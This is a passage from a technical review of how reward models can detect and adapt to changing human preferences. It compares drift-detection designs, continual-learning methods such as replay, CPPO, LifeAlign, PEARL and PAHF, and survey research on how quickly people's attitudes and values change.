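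If only one thing has changed, agreement should follow one of these patterns:

| Cause | Old pairs, panel | New pairs, panel | New pairs, newcomers | Quick repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People judge differently | Falls | Falls | Falls | Steady |
| Prompts or answers changed | Steady | Falls | Falls | Steady |
| Newcomers differ from the panel | Steady | Steady | Falls | Steady |
| Panel has become careless | Falls | Falls | Steady | Falls |

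The quick repeats matter because people often contradict themselves even within days. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* had ten participants judge the same pairs of answers again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 cases (68%). The rate was 74% when they had originally found one answer much better and 59% when they had found it only slightly better. With so few judgements, the overall figure has a margin of error of at least 11 percentage points. Still, if a developer relabelled old comparisons after a year and a third of the labels flipped, that alone would not show that anyone's values had changed.

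If every label has the same chance of matching the person's stable preference, a repeat rate of 68% implies that this chance is 80%, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Even a perfect reward model could then agree with only 80% of labels. If a model's agreement with labels fell from 70% to 65%, its agreement with stable preferences would have fallen from about 83% to 75%.

This noise also determines how many comparisons the fixed set needs. Each relabelled comparison has an old label and a new one, and only those where the label flipped provide evidence. Detecting the five-point fall takes about 1,100 relabelled comparisons if the repeat rate is 68%, or about 450 if it is 90%. A team that uses 100 of its 300 weekly labels on the fixed set would need 11 weeks to collect 1,100.

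*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) used two further checks in a study where people rated how similar two answers were. It repeated some pairs with the answers in reverse order to guard against raters favouring one side. It also included pairs of identical answers to catch careless rating, and raters passed this check in 46 of 48 cases.

An old answer about current events can become wrong even if people's values have not changed, so the fixed set should consist of questions whose answers stay correct over time. Long-serving panel members may also start to judge differently because of the work, which is another reason to keep recruiting newcomers and to have some of them judge the old pairs too.

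### Detectors that need no labels

Some detectors monitor only the inputs or the model's outputs. For a reward model, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* recommends tracking the distribution of scores, how often the system rejects answers, disagreement between several evaluators, and answers that score unusually high but do poorly on independent checks. These signals are easy to collect and can reveal that prompts or answers have changed.

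Label-free monitors cannot reveal that people now judge the same answers differently. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) explains why. Any statistic computed from the inputs alone keeps the same distribution as long as the inputs do, whatever happens to the labels. A frozen reward model's scores are such a statistic. If users turn against long answers but keep asking the same questions, the model will go on giving long answers the same high scores. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) likewise limits label-free detection to virtual drift and mixtures of virtual and real drift.

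The 14-detector benchmark shows how severe this limit is. A detector that monitored only the input features ranked first in every dataset when the experimenters suddenly rearranged the features, but its average rank was 13.1 when they swapped labels instead.

Label-free detectors are also prone to false alarms, because it is hard to distinguish noise from a change in the inputs. *Request-and-Reverify* (2018) therefore uses them as a first stage and requests labels only to verify a suspected drift. However, a change in values that leaves the inputs unchanged would never trigger a request. A developer who wants to detect such changes has to collect some labels even when the detector raises no alarm.

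### Published monitoring of real judgements

Few publications describe monitoring deployed reward models for drift. Kong and colleagues describe a similar practice at Netflix, where a language model checks explanations such as why a member might like a film. Each week, at least three people rate each of about 300 explanations, and the majority vote counts as correct. The system raises an alert if the model scores more than two standard deviations below the average human rater on any measure of agreement with that vote.

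This rule allows for weeks when unusually hard material makes the human raters disagree more with one another. But more disagreement may also be an early sign of gradual drift, in which case the wider margin would delay the alert. The rule raised no alerts during a five-week test. At 300 items a week, that is good evidence against a collapse but weak evidence against a five-point fall. The raters' written comments revealed recurring faults that the agreement scores had missed, such as comparisons between stand-up specials from very different cultures.

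Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) made the largest measurement of changing judgements in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*. They analysed 1.26 million votes cast on Arena between May 2023 and August 2024, using only pairs of language models whose versions never changed. Voters could prefer either answer, declare a tie or reject both as bad. For the same pair of models, the share of votes rejecting both answers rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, against an overall average of 17.1%.

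Chen and colleagues then tested the rival explanations with a design much like the one above. The rise remained when they controlled for the type of prompt (1.57 to 1.63 points a month) and within periods between changes to the website (1.03 to 2.61). It was 1.90 points a month within the same voter, identified by network address, and 2.30 for the same voter on the same pair of models. Voters who joined later were also harsher from their first recorded vote. People seem to have raised their standards as AI improved, though the data cannot show whether they demanded more or noticed more flaws.

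Voters' choices between answers did not shift in the same way. In 2024, the higher-rated model won about 66.5% of the votes that picked a winner, with no trend. A rule that always prefers the higher-rated model's answer acts as a very crude reward model, and its agreement with voters changed by no more than about 1.9 points in either direction over seven months. This average could hide opposite changes in different pairs of models, and it does not measure finer preferences, such as tone or length.

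A Bradley–Terry reward model would not reflect rising standards, because its predictions depend only on reward differences. This is harmless if the developer only wants to rank answers. But a model trained on thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, or a fixed score threshold for acceptable answers, would go out of date within months.

The study also suggests that the estimate of 1,370 labels is too low, because it treats labels as independent. When Chen and colleagues allowed for influences shared by all votes in the same week, the standard error of their main estimate rose from 0.07 to 0.18. Labels spread over many weeks are therefore better evidence of a trend than the same number collected in a single week.

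For 18 models with many votes, Chen and colleagues removed the shared trend by estimating each month's shift from pairs that did not include the model and subtracting it from the model's results. This reduced the average trend in rejections from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month. They suggest that stored prompts and answers would be an even stricter reference than unchanged models, because unchanged models still receive new prompts. They also recommend asking annotators both which answer is better and whether each one is acceptable, to separate changes in standards from changes in preferences.

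## Updating a reward model without losing what still holds

A change in what someone wants usually leaves much of it intact. A student who starts to prefer longer answers still wants true ones. Suppose truth adds 3 to an answer's reward, and that extra length used to subtract 1 but now adds 1. Under the Bradley–Terry model, her choices change as follows:

| Pair | Chance of choosing the first answer, before | Now |
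|---|---|---|
| True and short, or true and long | 73% | 27% |
| True and short, or false and short | 95% | 95% |
| True and short, or false and long | 98% | 88% |
| True and long, or false and short | 88% | 98% |

The old labels are now wrong only for pairs that differ in length alone. Deleting them all would remove much of the reward model's evidence that the developer wants true answers, but keeping them all may leave the model scoring short answers higher. A sliding window or a discount factor can only reduce one of these errors by increasing the other.

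A partial change is also easy to miss. Suppose that a tenth of all comparisons differ in length alone and that the changes in the last two rows cancel out. The reward model's overall agreement with her then falls by 4.6 points, and confirming a fall of about that size takes at least 680 new labels. On the pairs that differ in length alone, agreement falls from 73% to 27%, and about ten new labels on those pairs are enough to confirm the fall. It therefore helps to monitor agreement separately for each attribute that might change.

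### Replay and weight protection

A neural network trained only on new data tends to lose what it learned before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Continual learning is the study of how to prevent this. *Beyond Static Models*, a survey by Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), describes its usual goal as a low total loss over all the tasks so far. That goal assumes that the right answers to earlier tasks stay right. The survey notes that continual alignment, or updating a model as preferences change, cannot treat all old knowledge as equally reusable and must reweight competing preferences.

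Replay stores some old labels and mixes them into each new round of training. It treats old labels that new ones contradict like any others. If a fifth of the training labels for pairs that differ only in length are old, the model predicts that the student picks the short answer 36% of the time, instead of 27%. It still ranks the long answer first, but the reward difference is only 57% of the correct value. If more than half of the labels are old, it ranks the short answer first.

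Weight protection needs no stored labels. It estimates how important each of the network's weights was for the old task, and penalizes changes to the important ones:

loss = loss on new labels + λ × sum over weights of importance × (weight − old weight)²

Suppose a single weight represents the student's taste for length, with an old value of −1 and a correct new value of +1. If the penalty is three times as strong as the evidence from the new labels, training settles on (1 × 1 + 3 × (−1)) / 4 = −0.5, and the model still scores short answers higher. This averages old and new evidence, as pooling the labels does. Replay lets the developer find and remove the misleading labels, whereas weight protection leaves their influence in the weights, where only new evidence can outweigh it.

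In *CPPO*, Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2024) measured how well weight protection works for a reward model. They trained the model first on people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts about relationships, then on choices between summaries of posts about other topics.

| Reward model | Accuracy on relationship posts | Accuracy on other posts |
|---|---|---|
| After the first stage | 74.4% | not reported |
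| After both stages, without protection | 69.7% | 75.0% |
| After both stages, with protection | 72.0% | 74.8% |

Protecting the old weights halved forgetting and reduced accuracy on the new topics by only 0.1 points. But this was virtual drift, since only the topics changed. Protection should reduce accuracy much more when some of what the old weights encode has become false.

### CPPO and LifeAlign

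Developers often use a reward model to train a language model by reinforcement learning. The language model writes answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. CPPO is a version of this procedure for preferences that arrive in stages. It adds a penalty for departing from the previous stage's model, and adjusts the strength of learning and of retention for every sampled answer:

| Probability of the answer | Its reward | Learning | Retention |
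|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Stronger | Stronger |
| High | Low | Stronger | Weaker |
| Low | High | Stronger | Weaker |
| Low | Low | Weaker | Weaker |

"High" and "low" mean more than a set number of standard deviations from the average of the batch. Answers in between get standard weights.

The second row allows CPPO to revise a preference. When the student starts to dislike short answers, the language model still writes them with high probability, but they now score low, so CPPO relaxes retention for them. This works only if the reward model already reflects her new taste. Zhang and colleagues train the reward model with weight protection and assume that its scores for old prompts stay about the same. That assumption is false when people change their minds about old answers. They motivate CPPO with the shifts in policy and opinion during the COVID-19 pandemic, but their test data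 contain no such shift. *COPR* (2024), from the same group, extended the tests from two stages to three datasets.

In *LifeAlign*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) consider both sets of tests too small to capture real changes in values. Their method combines direct preference optimization (DPO) with replay. After each task, it adds a fifth of the task's labels to a fixed-size buffer, dropping the oldest labels when the buffer is full. It also multiplies the DPO loss for each label by (1 − p)², where p is the probability the model currently gives to the recorded choice, so labels the model already predicts well have little effect on training.

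This protects old knowledge that is still valid, but it gives contradicted labels extra influence. Once the model predicts the student's new choice with 80% probability, the factor is 0.04 for a label that agrees with that choice and 0.64 for an old label that contradicts it. If one in five labels for a pair contradicts the rest, ordinary DPO converges to 80% for the majority choice, while LifeAlign's loss converges to about 63%.

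A further step limits how each round of training can change the weights. Li and colleagues first remove the small components of the change as noise, then split the rest into a part that lies along the changes from earlier tasks and a part at right angles to them. They add the second part in full but multiply the first by a factor between 0 and 1. An exact reversal of an old preference lies entirely along an earlier change, so the factor scales all of it. With a factor of 0.5, a change meant to turn a penalty on long answers into an equally large reward would only remove the penalty, and with a factor of 0, the model could never reverse anything it had learned.

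Li and colleagues report that LifeAlign outperformed earlier methods on a sequence of six existing datasets covering qualities such as helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness. The datasets mostly test whether a model can add new kinds of preference while keeping the old ones, which is what LifeAlign is designed to do.

The closest measurement of partial revision is of factual knowledge rather than rewards. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares eight ways of updating an 8-billion-parameter language model with monthly changes in Wikipedia. Facts that stayed the same between snapshots tested retention. Scores measured overlap with the correct answer on a scale from 0 to 1. A method that pulls the model towards its own previous version did badly on the changed facts, and its score on the stable ones fell from about 0.30 to 0.15. A method that rewrites the model's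 instructions was best at learning changes, but its score on stable facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. Reinforcement learning best balanced learning and retention, although it did poorly in another test with noisy stock-market data.

The instruction-rewriting method was never scored on the stable facts during its updates, which may explain the loss. A developer updating a reward model could avoid a similar loss by testing every new version on two sets of comparisons, one where people have changed their minds and one where they have not.

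### How PEARL restores uncertainty

*PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, November 2026) describes a bandit method for rewards that change only in part. The method chooses one of several answers written by different language models and receives a rating for that answer only. A small neural network turns the user's profile and each answer into 128 features and predicts a rating from them. The language models stay unchanged.

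The method keeps an uncertainty matrix, A. It starts as λ times the identity matrix, and each rated answer with feature vector g adds g gᵀ to it. The uncertainty about an answer is

√(gᵀ A⁻¹ g)

which is small if the learner has rated many answers with similar features. In the standard method, NeuralUCB, ratings can only reduce uncertainty. If a user then reverses a well-established preference, the learner has little reason to explore the affected answers.

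PEARL also tracks how badly it predicts each user's ratings. After every rating, it updates a running error:

new running error = 0.3 × old running error + 0.7 × size of the latest error

It then picks the answer with the highest value of

predicted rating + 4 × running error × uncertainty

For a user whose ratings it predicts well, it therefore nearly always picks the answer with the highest predicted rating.

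The third component restores lost uncertainty. If the latest error exceeds the running error, and the running error is above 0.05, PEARL adds

0.01 × error² × g gᵀ

to A⁻¹. This raises the uncertainty only in the direction of the answer whose rating it mispredicted. A cap keeps the uncertainty in any direction from exceeding its value before the first rating.

Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy illustrate the idea with a user who cares about verbosity and formality. Suppose the learner has rated 99 answers that vary only in verbosity and 99 that vary only in formality, with a feature value of 1 each and λ = 1. Its uncertainty is then 0.1 in both directions. The user's taste in verbosity now flips. PEARL predicts a rating of 0.9 for a terse answer and gets 0.2, an error of 0.7, and the same happens on the next four terse answers. If the running error was 0.1 before the flip, the quantities change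 as follows:

| | Before the flip | After one failed prediction | After five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running error | 0.10 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| Uncertainty about verbosity | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Uncertainty about formality | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Exploration bonus for verbosity | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Exploration bonus for formality | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.28 |

The learner retains what it learned about formality, whereas discounting would have raised both uncertainties to 0.18. However, most of the immediate rise in exploration comes from the running error, which affects both attributes. The restored uncertainty matters more as failures accumulate.

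The example works neatly because each answer varies in only one attribute. If every answer is clearly terse or wordy and also clearly formal or informal, a failed prediction adds the same amount of uncertainty to both attributes, even if only the preference about verbosity has changed. In practice, PEARL's selectivity depends on whether the network's features separate the attributes.

The restored uncertainty affects only which answers the learner tries. PEARL revises its predictions by retraining the network every 1,000 interactions on a sliding window of at most the latest 2,000. It then rebuilds the uncertainty matrix, so a restoration lasts only until the next retraining.

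The running error responds to a change after a single rating, far sooner than the GLR test, because it does nothing to limit false alarms. Errors often exceed the recent average even when nothing has changed, and PEARL's restoration step ran in about 40% of interactions. False alarms do little harm here, since small errors restore little uncertainty.

Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy also prove a regret bound in which the regret from exploration depends mainly on the number of users whose preferences shift. For their own experiment, with about 50,000 interactions and 750 shifted users, they calculate one term of the bound as about 161,000, although no learner could lose more than about 50,000 because ratings lie between 0 and 1. They also show that if 5 of 128 feature directions change, uniform forgetting must add about 25 times as much total uncertainty as forgetting only in those directions.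 This result explains why selective forgetting should help, but it does not bound regret.

### How PEARL performed

The main experiment used PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people rated answers from 21 language models. Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy kept 5,011 interactions with four candidate answers and clearly different ratings. They trained the network on half of each user's data and then reversed all the ratings of some users, so that their favourite answers became their least favourite. The table shows the average reward on the tenth pass through the data, over 20 runs:

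| Method | 25% of users reversed | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEARL | 0.651 | 0.641 | 0.667 |
| PEARL without restored uncertainty | 0.649 | 0.616 | 0.640 |
| NeuralUCB with fixed exploration | 0.639 | 0.610 | 0.632 |
| Greedy choice, with retraining | 0.631 | 0.601 | 0.621 |
| No retraining | 0.604 | 0.541 | 0.480 |
| Random choice | 0.548 | 0.542 | 0.537 |

When half the users' preferences were reversed, PEARL scored 4.0 percentage points above greedy choice, which always picks the answer with the highest predicted rating. It scored 2.5 points above the next-best neural bandit, which was PEARL without the restoration step. Discounting scored 0.614 at best and sliding windows scored between 0.544 and 0.560, so PEARL led these methods by about 3 to 10 points. When no preferences changed, PEARL scored 0.681 and greedy choice 0.684, a difference that could be due to chance.

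These results support exploring more after failed predictions, but they are weaker evidence for selective forgetting. A variant that restored uncertainty after every interaction scored 0.637, just 0.4 points below the version that restored it only after failures. In a separate check with the same settings, PEARL's lead over greedy choice was 2.8 points instead of 4.0.

The experiment also did not test partial change within a person. Some users kept their tastes, but each affected user's ratings reversed completely, including any preference for accurate or helpful answers, so the change was partial only across the population. Nobody has yet shown on these data that PEARL can revise a user's taste in verbosity while preserving a taste for formality.

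Another limitation is that PEARL made ten passes over the same interactions, because PRISM has only about three suitable ones per user. After one pass, greedy choice led by 1.3 points when preferences were reversed for a quarter of users, there was no significant difference at half, and PEARL led by 4.7 points at three quarters. A real assistant gets each interaction only once, so PEARL would probably need users to rate many more answers.

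In the decelerating-drift test described earlier, preferences reversed over three passes and then settled. Greedy choice was ahead during the drift, with 0.603 to PEARL's 0.595 on the third pass. PEARL finished 3.6 points ahead of greedy choice, but only 0.2 points ahead of the version without restored uncertainty. Restoring uncertainty probably added little because the running error rises along with the individual errors during a slow change, so few of them stand out.

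Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy left out drift at a constant rate because they consider it unrealistic. They think preferences settle after a transition, but they cite no evidence for this. As described earlier, Arena voters' standards kept rising for over a year, which is a counterexample over a moderate period. Constant drift would also be a harder test for PEARL, which gained its lead over greedy choice only after preferences had settled.

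### Notes that the agent can rewrite

An assistant can also store preferences as text, outside the network. Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026) built such a system, PAHF, in *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*. It keeps short notes about each user, such as "favourite drink is Coke", and works in three steps:

1. Look up notes that bear on the request. If the request is ambiguous and no note helps, ask the user.
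2. Act on the notes and any answer.
3. If the user corrects the action, update the notes. If an existing note is similar enough to the new information, a language model rewrites it. Otherwise, add a new note.

When the user says she now prefers Sprite, PAHF replaces the old preference and leaves its other notes about her unchanged. This kind of partial revision is difficult in a neural network. PAHF must match the new information to the right note, though. If the new information looks too different from the old note, both remain, and an exception such as "tea when sleepy" could overwrite the general rule if the two look too similar.

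Liang and colleagues prove that if preferences can change, an agent that asks questions only when it is uncertain also needs corrections after its mistakes. An agent with a clear note about Coke sees no ambiguity, so it does not ask. Nothing it observes before acting reveals the change, so it can repeat the same mistake for a number of rounds proportional to T. If the user corrects every mistake, the agent makes at most about one mistake per change. An agent could also discover changes by occasionally asking about settled preferences, a form of forced exploration.

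With S changes, a share a of ambiguous rounds, and k questions with m possible answers in each of those rounds, the expected number of mistakes is of order

S + a × T × m^(−k)

If 30% of 1,000 rounds are ambiguous, asking two questions with four possible answers each leaves about 19 mistakes from ambiguity, plus one per change. This is far below the √(ST) rate for bandits because a correction identifies the right action, while a rating shows only how good the chosen action was. The bound also assumes that users always notice mistakes and correct them accurately.

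Liang and colleagues tested PAHF with language models playing the users. The agent first learned one set of preferences. The users then switched to another, and the agent received feedback again before a final test without feedback. The table shows success rates in that final test:

| Agent | Household tasks | Online shopping |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 44.8% | 27.0% |
| Asks before acting, no corrections | 35.7% | 56.0% |
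| Learns from corrections only | 68.3% | 66.9% |
| PAHF, with both | 68.8% | 70.3% |

In the household tasks, an agent that could only ask questions did worse than one without a memory, because it kept acting on outdated notes. The success rates combine preferences that changed with those that stayed the same, so they do not measure how many valid notes the updates damaged.

### Learning a reward function from examples

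A reward model can also adapt through its input, without changing its weights. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (Sun, Xu and Wei, 2026) trains a transformer, the type of network behind language models, on comparisons from many kinds of people. To predict a new person's choice, the model takes a few of that person's earlier comparisons as input along with the new pair. A developer can therefore remove the influence of contradicted labels by leaving them out of the input, but has to know which labels to leave out.

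Sun and colleagues prove that a simple version of this model cannot adapt to everyone if it sees only which answer each person chose. Let x be the difference between two answers' features, θ the person's weights for those features, and z the choice, recorded as +1 or −1. The proof runs as follows:

1. The model summarizes the examples by the average of z × x. With unlimited examples, this approaches the average of tanh(x · θ / 2) × x.
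2. It multiplies this summary by a fixed matrix, learned in training, to estimate θ.
3. To be right for everyone, this one matrix would have to turn the summary back into θ for every possible person. But the tanh curve flattens out for strong preferences, and no fixed matrix can undo a curve.

Suppose every pair differs by one unit in truthfulness and one unit in length, in either direction, and the person's weights are 4 for truthfulness and 1 for length. The summary is then about 0.95 for truthfulness and 0.04 for length. The strong preference nearly hides the weak one, so a 4 to 1 ratio in the weights becomes about 23 to 1 in the summary.

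Sun and colleagues' theorem on adapting from binary choices covers only a one-layer model with a fixed linear read-out, although they describe such adaptation as fundamentally impossible even for expressive transformers. An ordinary Bradley–Terry fit can recover the weights from the same choices, given enough varied pairs, because it accounts for the logistic curve relating reward differences to choice probabilities. The theorem is therefore a reason to be wary of the fixed linear read-out, but it doesn't limit what other methods can learn from choices.

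Their remedy is to record how long people take to decide. They assume that a person accumulates noisy evidence at a speed equal to the reward difference, and chooses once it reaches a boundary. Strong preferences then lead to quick decisions, and

reward difference = ½ × average choice / average decision time

This identity removes the curve. The next table shows why decision times may also help with drift detection (the time units are arbitrary):

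| Reward difference | Chance of choosing the better answer | Average decision time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 0.231 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.190 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 0.121 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 0.083 |

If the better answer's lead shrinks from 6 to 4, the chance of choosing it falls by only 1.6 percentage points, but the average decision takes 45% longer.

In Sun and colleagues' simulations with a small language model, accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of people rose from 69.4% to 87.5% when the model was also given response times. On familiar kinds, it fell from 92.5% to 90.5%. In data from 42 people choosing between foods, response times raised accuracy on new participants from 63.1% to 70.5% with 16 examples per person, but by only 2.4 points with four.

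These tests involved new people rather than people who had changed their minds, but the model handles both the same way. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that measuring response times is the main difficulty. For written answers, reading time would probably hide much of the signal, since a long answer takes longer to judge no matter how clear the preference is.

### Preferences that return

If a student wants short answers on weekdays and long ones at weekends, weekday labels become misleading every Saturday and valid again every Monday. A method that discards those labels has to relearn the same preference each week. Storing the weekday model and reusing it from Monday is better.

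In *Enhancing Bandit Algorithms with LLMs for Time-varying User Preferences in Streaming Recommendations*, Shen, Zhan and colleagues (2026) update a recommender system's model of user preferences without losing what still holds. Their method is meant for patterns like those in location data from New York, where people visit offices and coffee shops on weekday mornings but gyms and churches on weekend mornings. It divides the week into 35 periods, five per day. A hypernetwork (a network that produces another model's weights) takes the period as input and produces the preference weights for it. Feedback from Monday morning therefore mainly changes the predictions for Monday mornings.

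Separate models for each period would have too little data, because a student who asks five questions a day supplies an average of only one label per period each week. The hypernetwork can share what it learns between similar periods and users. A language model generates simulated interactions to train it before real use. Shen and colleagues prove that regret grows more slowly than T when preferences vary with these periods, but the method requires knowing the schedule in advance.

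Kate's interest in racing drivers follows no such schedule. In such cases, a developer can save a copy of the reward model whenever preferences change and check later whether an old copy fits again. Suppose the saved model predicts that a user will choose A over B 80% of the time, and the current one predicts 20%. About six new labels on such pairs are typically enough to favour the right model by odds of 99 to 1, far fewer than it would take to learn a complete new set of preferences.

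Some continual-learning methods keep a separate module for each task and freeze the old ones. Chen, Sun and colleagues say this nearly eliminates forgetting, but storage keeps growing and predictions are slightly slower. For recurring preferences, each module could hold one version of a user's tastes, so contradictory labels would not interfere with each other.

### Comparing the methods

| Method | Effect on a contradicted label | Main cost | Guarantee under changing preferences |
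|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Keeps training on it | Stored labels and longer training | None |
| Weight protection | Keeps its influence in the weights | One importance score per weight | None |
| CPPO | Relaxes retention if the reward model has changed | Reinforcement learning at each stage | None |
| LifeAlign | Gives it extra influence until it leaves the buffer | Stored labels and past weight changes | None |
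| PEARL | Stops training on it and explores more | Some worse answers during exploration | Regret bound, too loose to be informative in its own test |
| PAHF | Rewrites the matching note | Corrections from the user | About one mistake per change if corrections are reliable |
| In-context adaptation | Uses it until the developer removes it | Examples for every prediction, and response times | Error tends to zero with unlimited data, for a one-layer model |
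| Hypernetwork for recurring tastes | Keeps it for the same time of the week | A schedule known in advance | Sublinear regret if preferences follow the schedule |

Continual-learning methods are a good choice when the questions change but people's judgements do not. When people reverse some of their judgements, replay seems the easiest of these methods to repair because, unlike with weight protection, the developer can relabel a sample of the stored comparisons for each attribute and delete those that no longer hold.

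PAHF's notes are the easiest to revise but cover only preferences that a user can put into words. It might be sensible to have a reward model learn the qualities most users want and to keep each user's explicit, changeable wishes in notes. If the shared preferences changed, the developer would still have to revise the reward model.

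## Slow value change and abrupt preference change compared

How much past data a tracker should use depends on how fast people change. Sociologists and psychologists have measured this by asking the same people the same questions repeatedly over several years.

### Lasting change in adults' attitudes

People often answer a question differently the second time without having changed their minds. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, looked for the changes that last. They used the General Social Survey, which interviewed samples of American adults three times, about two years apart, between 2006 and 2014. They compared two models of how a person answers:

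- **Active updating:** new answer = previous answer + new influences
- **Settled dispositions:** new answer = fixed personal baseline + passing influences

If people update, their second answer predicts their third better than their first does. But if they are settled, both predict the third equally well, because every answer is the same baseline plus noise.

One question was whether a woman should be able to get a legal abortion after a rape. Of the 2,259 people who answered it three times, 257 switched between the first and second interviews. If all 257 had been wavering around a fixed baseline, about half of them, or 129, would have repeated their new answer at the third interview, but 147 did. Kiley and Vaisey count the excess of 18 people, less than 1% of the sample, as evidence of lasting change.

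That subtraction seems to give about half the right number, because it treats the people who changed for good as if they had only an even chance of repeating their new answer. If 37 people changed for good and the other 220 split evenly, 147 people would repeat their new answer. But 37 is still only 1.6% of the sample, compared with the 11% who switched between the first two interviews.

Of the 183 questions, 75 showed no sign of lasting change. By Kiley and Vaisey's count, fewer than 1% of people made a lasting change on any given question in most cases, and the share never exceeded 5%. Gay rights were an exception, with signs of lasting change on all six questions. In a follow-up, *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, Vaisey and Kiley (2021) analysed the three panels separately with a different statistical method. The settled model fitted better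 in 71% of 536 cases and the updating model in 16%.

The 2020 method removes any shift that all respondents share, so it can miss a whole population moving in one direction, which matters for reward models. Support for marijuana legalization is a likely example. *The promises and pitfalls of using panel data* (Keskintürk, Bello and Vaisey, 2026) reports that it rose from about 35% in 2006 to nearly 60% in less than ten years. Kiley and Vaisey found few lasting personal changes on this question and attributed the rise mainly to younger generations replacing older ones. That explanation is hard to believe because, if about 2% of adults are replaced each year, ten years of replacement could add at most 20 points, even if every newcomer supported legalization and everyone who died had opposed it.

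Longer studies find more lasting change. Lersch (2023), in *Change in personal culture over the life course*, concluded that people change persistently as they age, but that the changes are small compared with the stable differences between people. Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues, in *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, put the average change Lersch found at 0.07 standard deviations per decade. On a yes-or-no question that divides people evenly, that would be 3.5 percentage points.

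Edelmann and colleagues analysed 609 questions from seven surveys in five countries. Lasting personal change typically accounted for 3–8% of the variation in answers, while temporary fluctuation and measurement error accounted for 22–37%. A reward model with a very short memory would therefore mostly track noise.

### Basic values

Attitudes concern particular issues, whereas values are the broader goals behind them. Psychologists often use a scheme by Shalom Schwartz, which distinguishes ten values, including security, benevolence, hedonism and power. The scheme arranges the values in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting ones opposite. For example, "conservation" values (security, conformity and tradition) lie opposite "openness to change" values (self-direction and stimulation).

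Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022), in *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, followed 1,599 Dutch people through seven surveys between 2008 and 2020. For each value, they ranked people by how much importance each person gave it and measured how stable the ranking was. The average correlation was 0.53 between consecutive surveys, which were one to three years apart, and 0.44 over all 12 years. If noise were the only cause of change, the correlation would be the same over any interval. Dividing 0.44 by 0.53 gives a rough estimate of 0.83 for the correlation of the underlying values over the longer period, so most of the apparent change was probably noise.

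Most of the real change occurred among the youngest participants. In 2008, Millennials gave stimulation much more weight than the Silent Generation, the oldest group in the study. By 2020, about two thirds of that gap had disappeared, mainly because Millennials had come to value stimulation less. A researcher with only the 2008 data could have mistaken the gap for a permanent difference between generations. Individual rankings of the values also changed most among Millennials.

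Values may settle during people's twenties. In *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood*, Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues surveyed 270 people aged 20 to 28 at the start. The average correlation between earlier and later value scores was 0.69 over the first four years and 0.77 over the next four. A reward model for students may therefore need to discount old data faster than one for their parents.

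### Same-sex marriage in the United States

American opinion on same-sex marriage changed unusually fast for a moral question. The table combines the figures in Gallup's *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026) with earlier readings from Gallup:

| Year | Support for legal same-sex marriage | Average change per year since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 27% | – |
| 2004 | 42% | +1.9 points |
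| 2016 | 61% | +1.6 points |
| 2022 | 71% | +1.7 points |
| 2026 | 65% | −1.5 points |

The rise was steady for 26 years before it reversed. Extending the trend from 2022 would have given a forecast of about 78% for 2026, which is 13 points too high, while assuming no further change would have given one six points too high. This is a reason to prefer a plain sliding window to a method that extrapolates trends.

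These polls questioned different people each time. To see whether individuals changed, *Changing Attitudes Toward Same-Sex Marriage* (Lee and Mutz, 2018) used a panel of 1,378 people who had answered the same questions in 2008, 2014 and 2016. Between consecutive surveys, 16–29% changed their answer, mostly towards support. The increase in support did not depend on age, region, race or education. People who came to know someone gay, became less religious or gained more education were more likely to become supportive.

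Kranjac and Wagmiller (2021), in *Attitudinal Change, Cohort Replacement, and the Liberalization of Attitudes about Same-sex Relationships*, estimated how much each process contributed. Their data cover a related question, whether sex between two adults of the same sex is "not wrong at all". Agreement rose from 11.8% in 1973 to 58.3% in 2018. They fitted a regression on survey year and birth year, which separates change within generations from the replacement of one generation by another:

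| Period | Change within generations | Replacement of generations |
|---|---|---|
| 1973–1991 | −4.6 points | +4.8 points |
| 1991–2002 | +9.6 points | +4.9 points |
| 2002–2018 | +21.0 points | +8.2 points |

In the first period, replacement and change within generations almost cancelled out, so opinion looked stable while its composition was changing. In the last period, replacement contributed about half a point a year and change within generations contributed 1.3 points a year. A developer who kept the same annotators throughout that period would have missed the 8.2 points from replacement, since nobody younger would have joined. This is another reason to recruit newcomers to the annotator panel.

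### Changes within weeks

Public opinion can also shift almost overnight. AFP's *Overwhelming support for NATO bid among Finns* (2022) reports that Finnish support for joining NATO had long been steady at 20–30%. Stars and Stripes (2022) reported 53% support in a poll taken from 23 to 25 February 2022, as Russia invaded Ukraine. Support was 60% in March and 76% in May. A separate survey by the Finnish think tank EVA, reported in *Russia's invasion of Ukraine shifted the opinion of a majority of Finns* (2022), also found 60% support that spring. The invasion caused a jump of at least 20 points, followed by two months of rapid drift.

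EVA attributes the shift to a belief that Finland's security situation had fundamentally changed. Finns probably wanted safety as much as before but changed their minds about how to achieve it. Perhaps many abrupt preference changes come from new information, while people's underlying values stay much the same.

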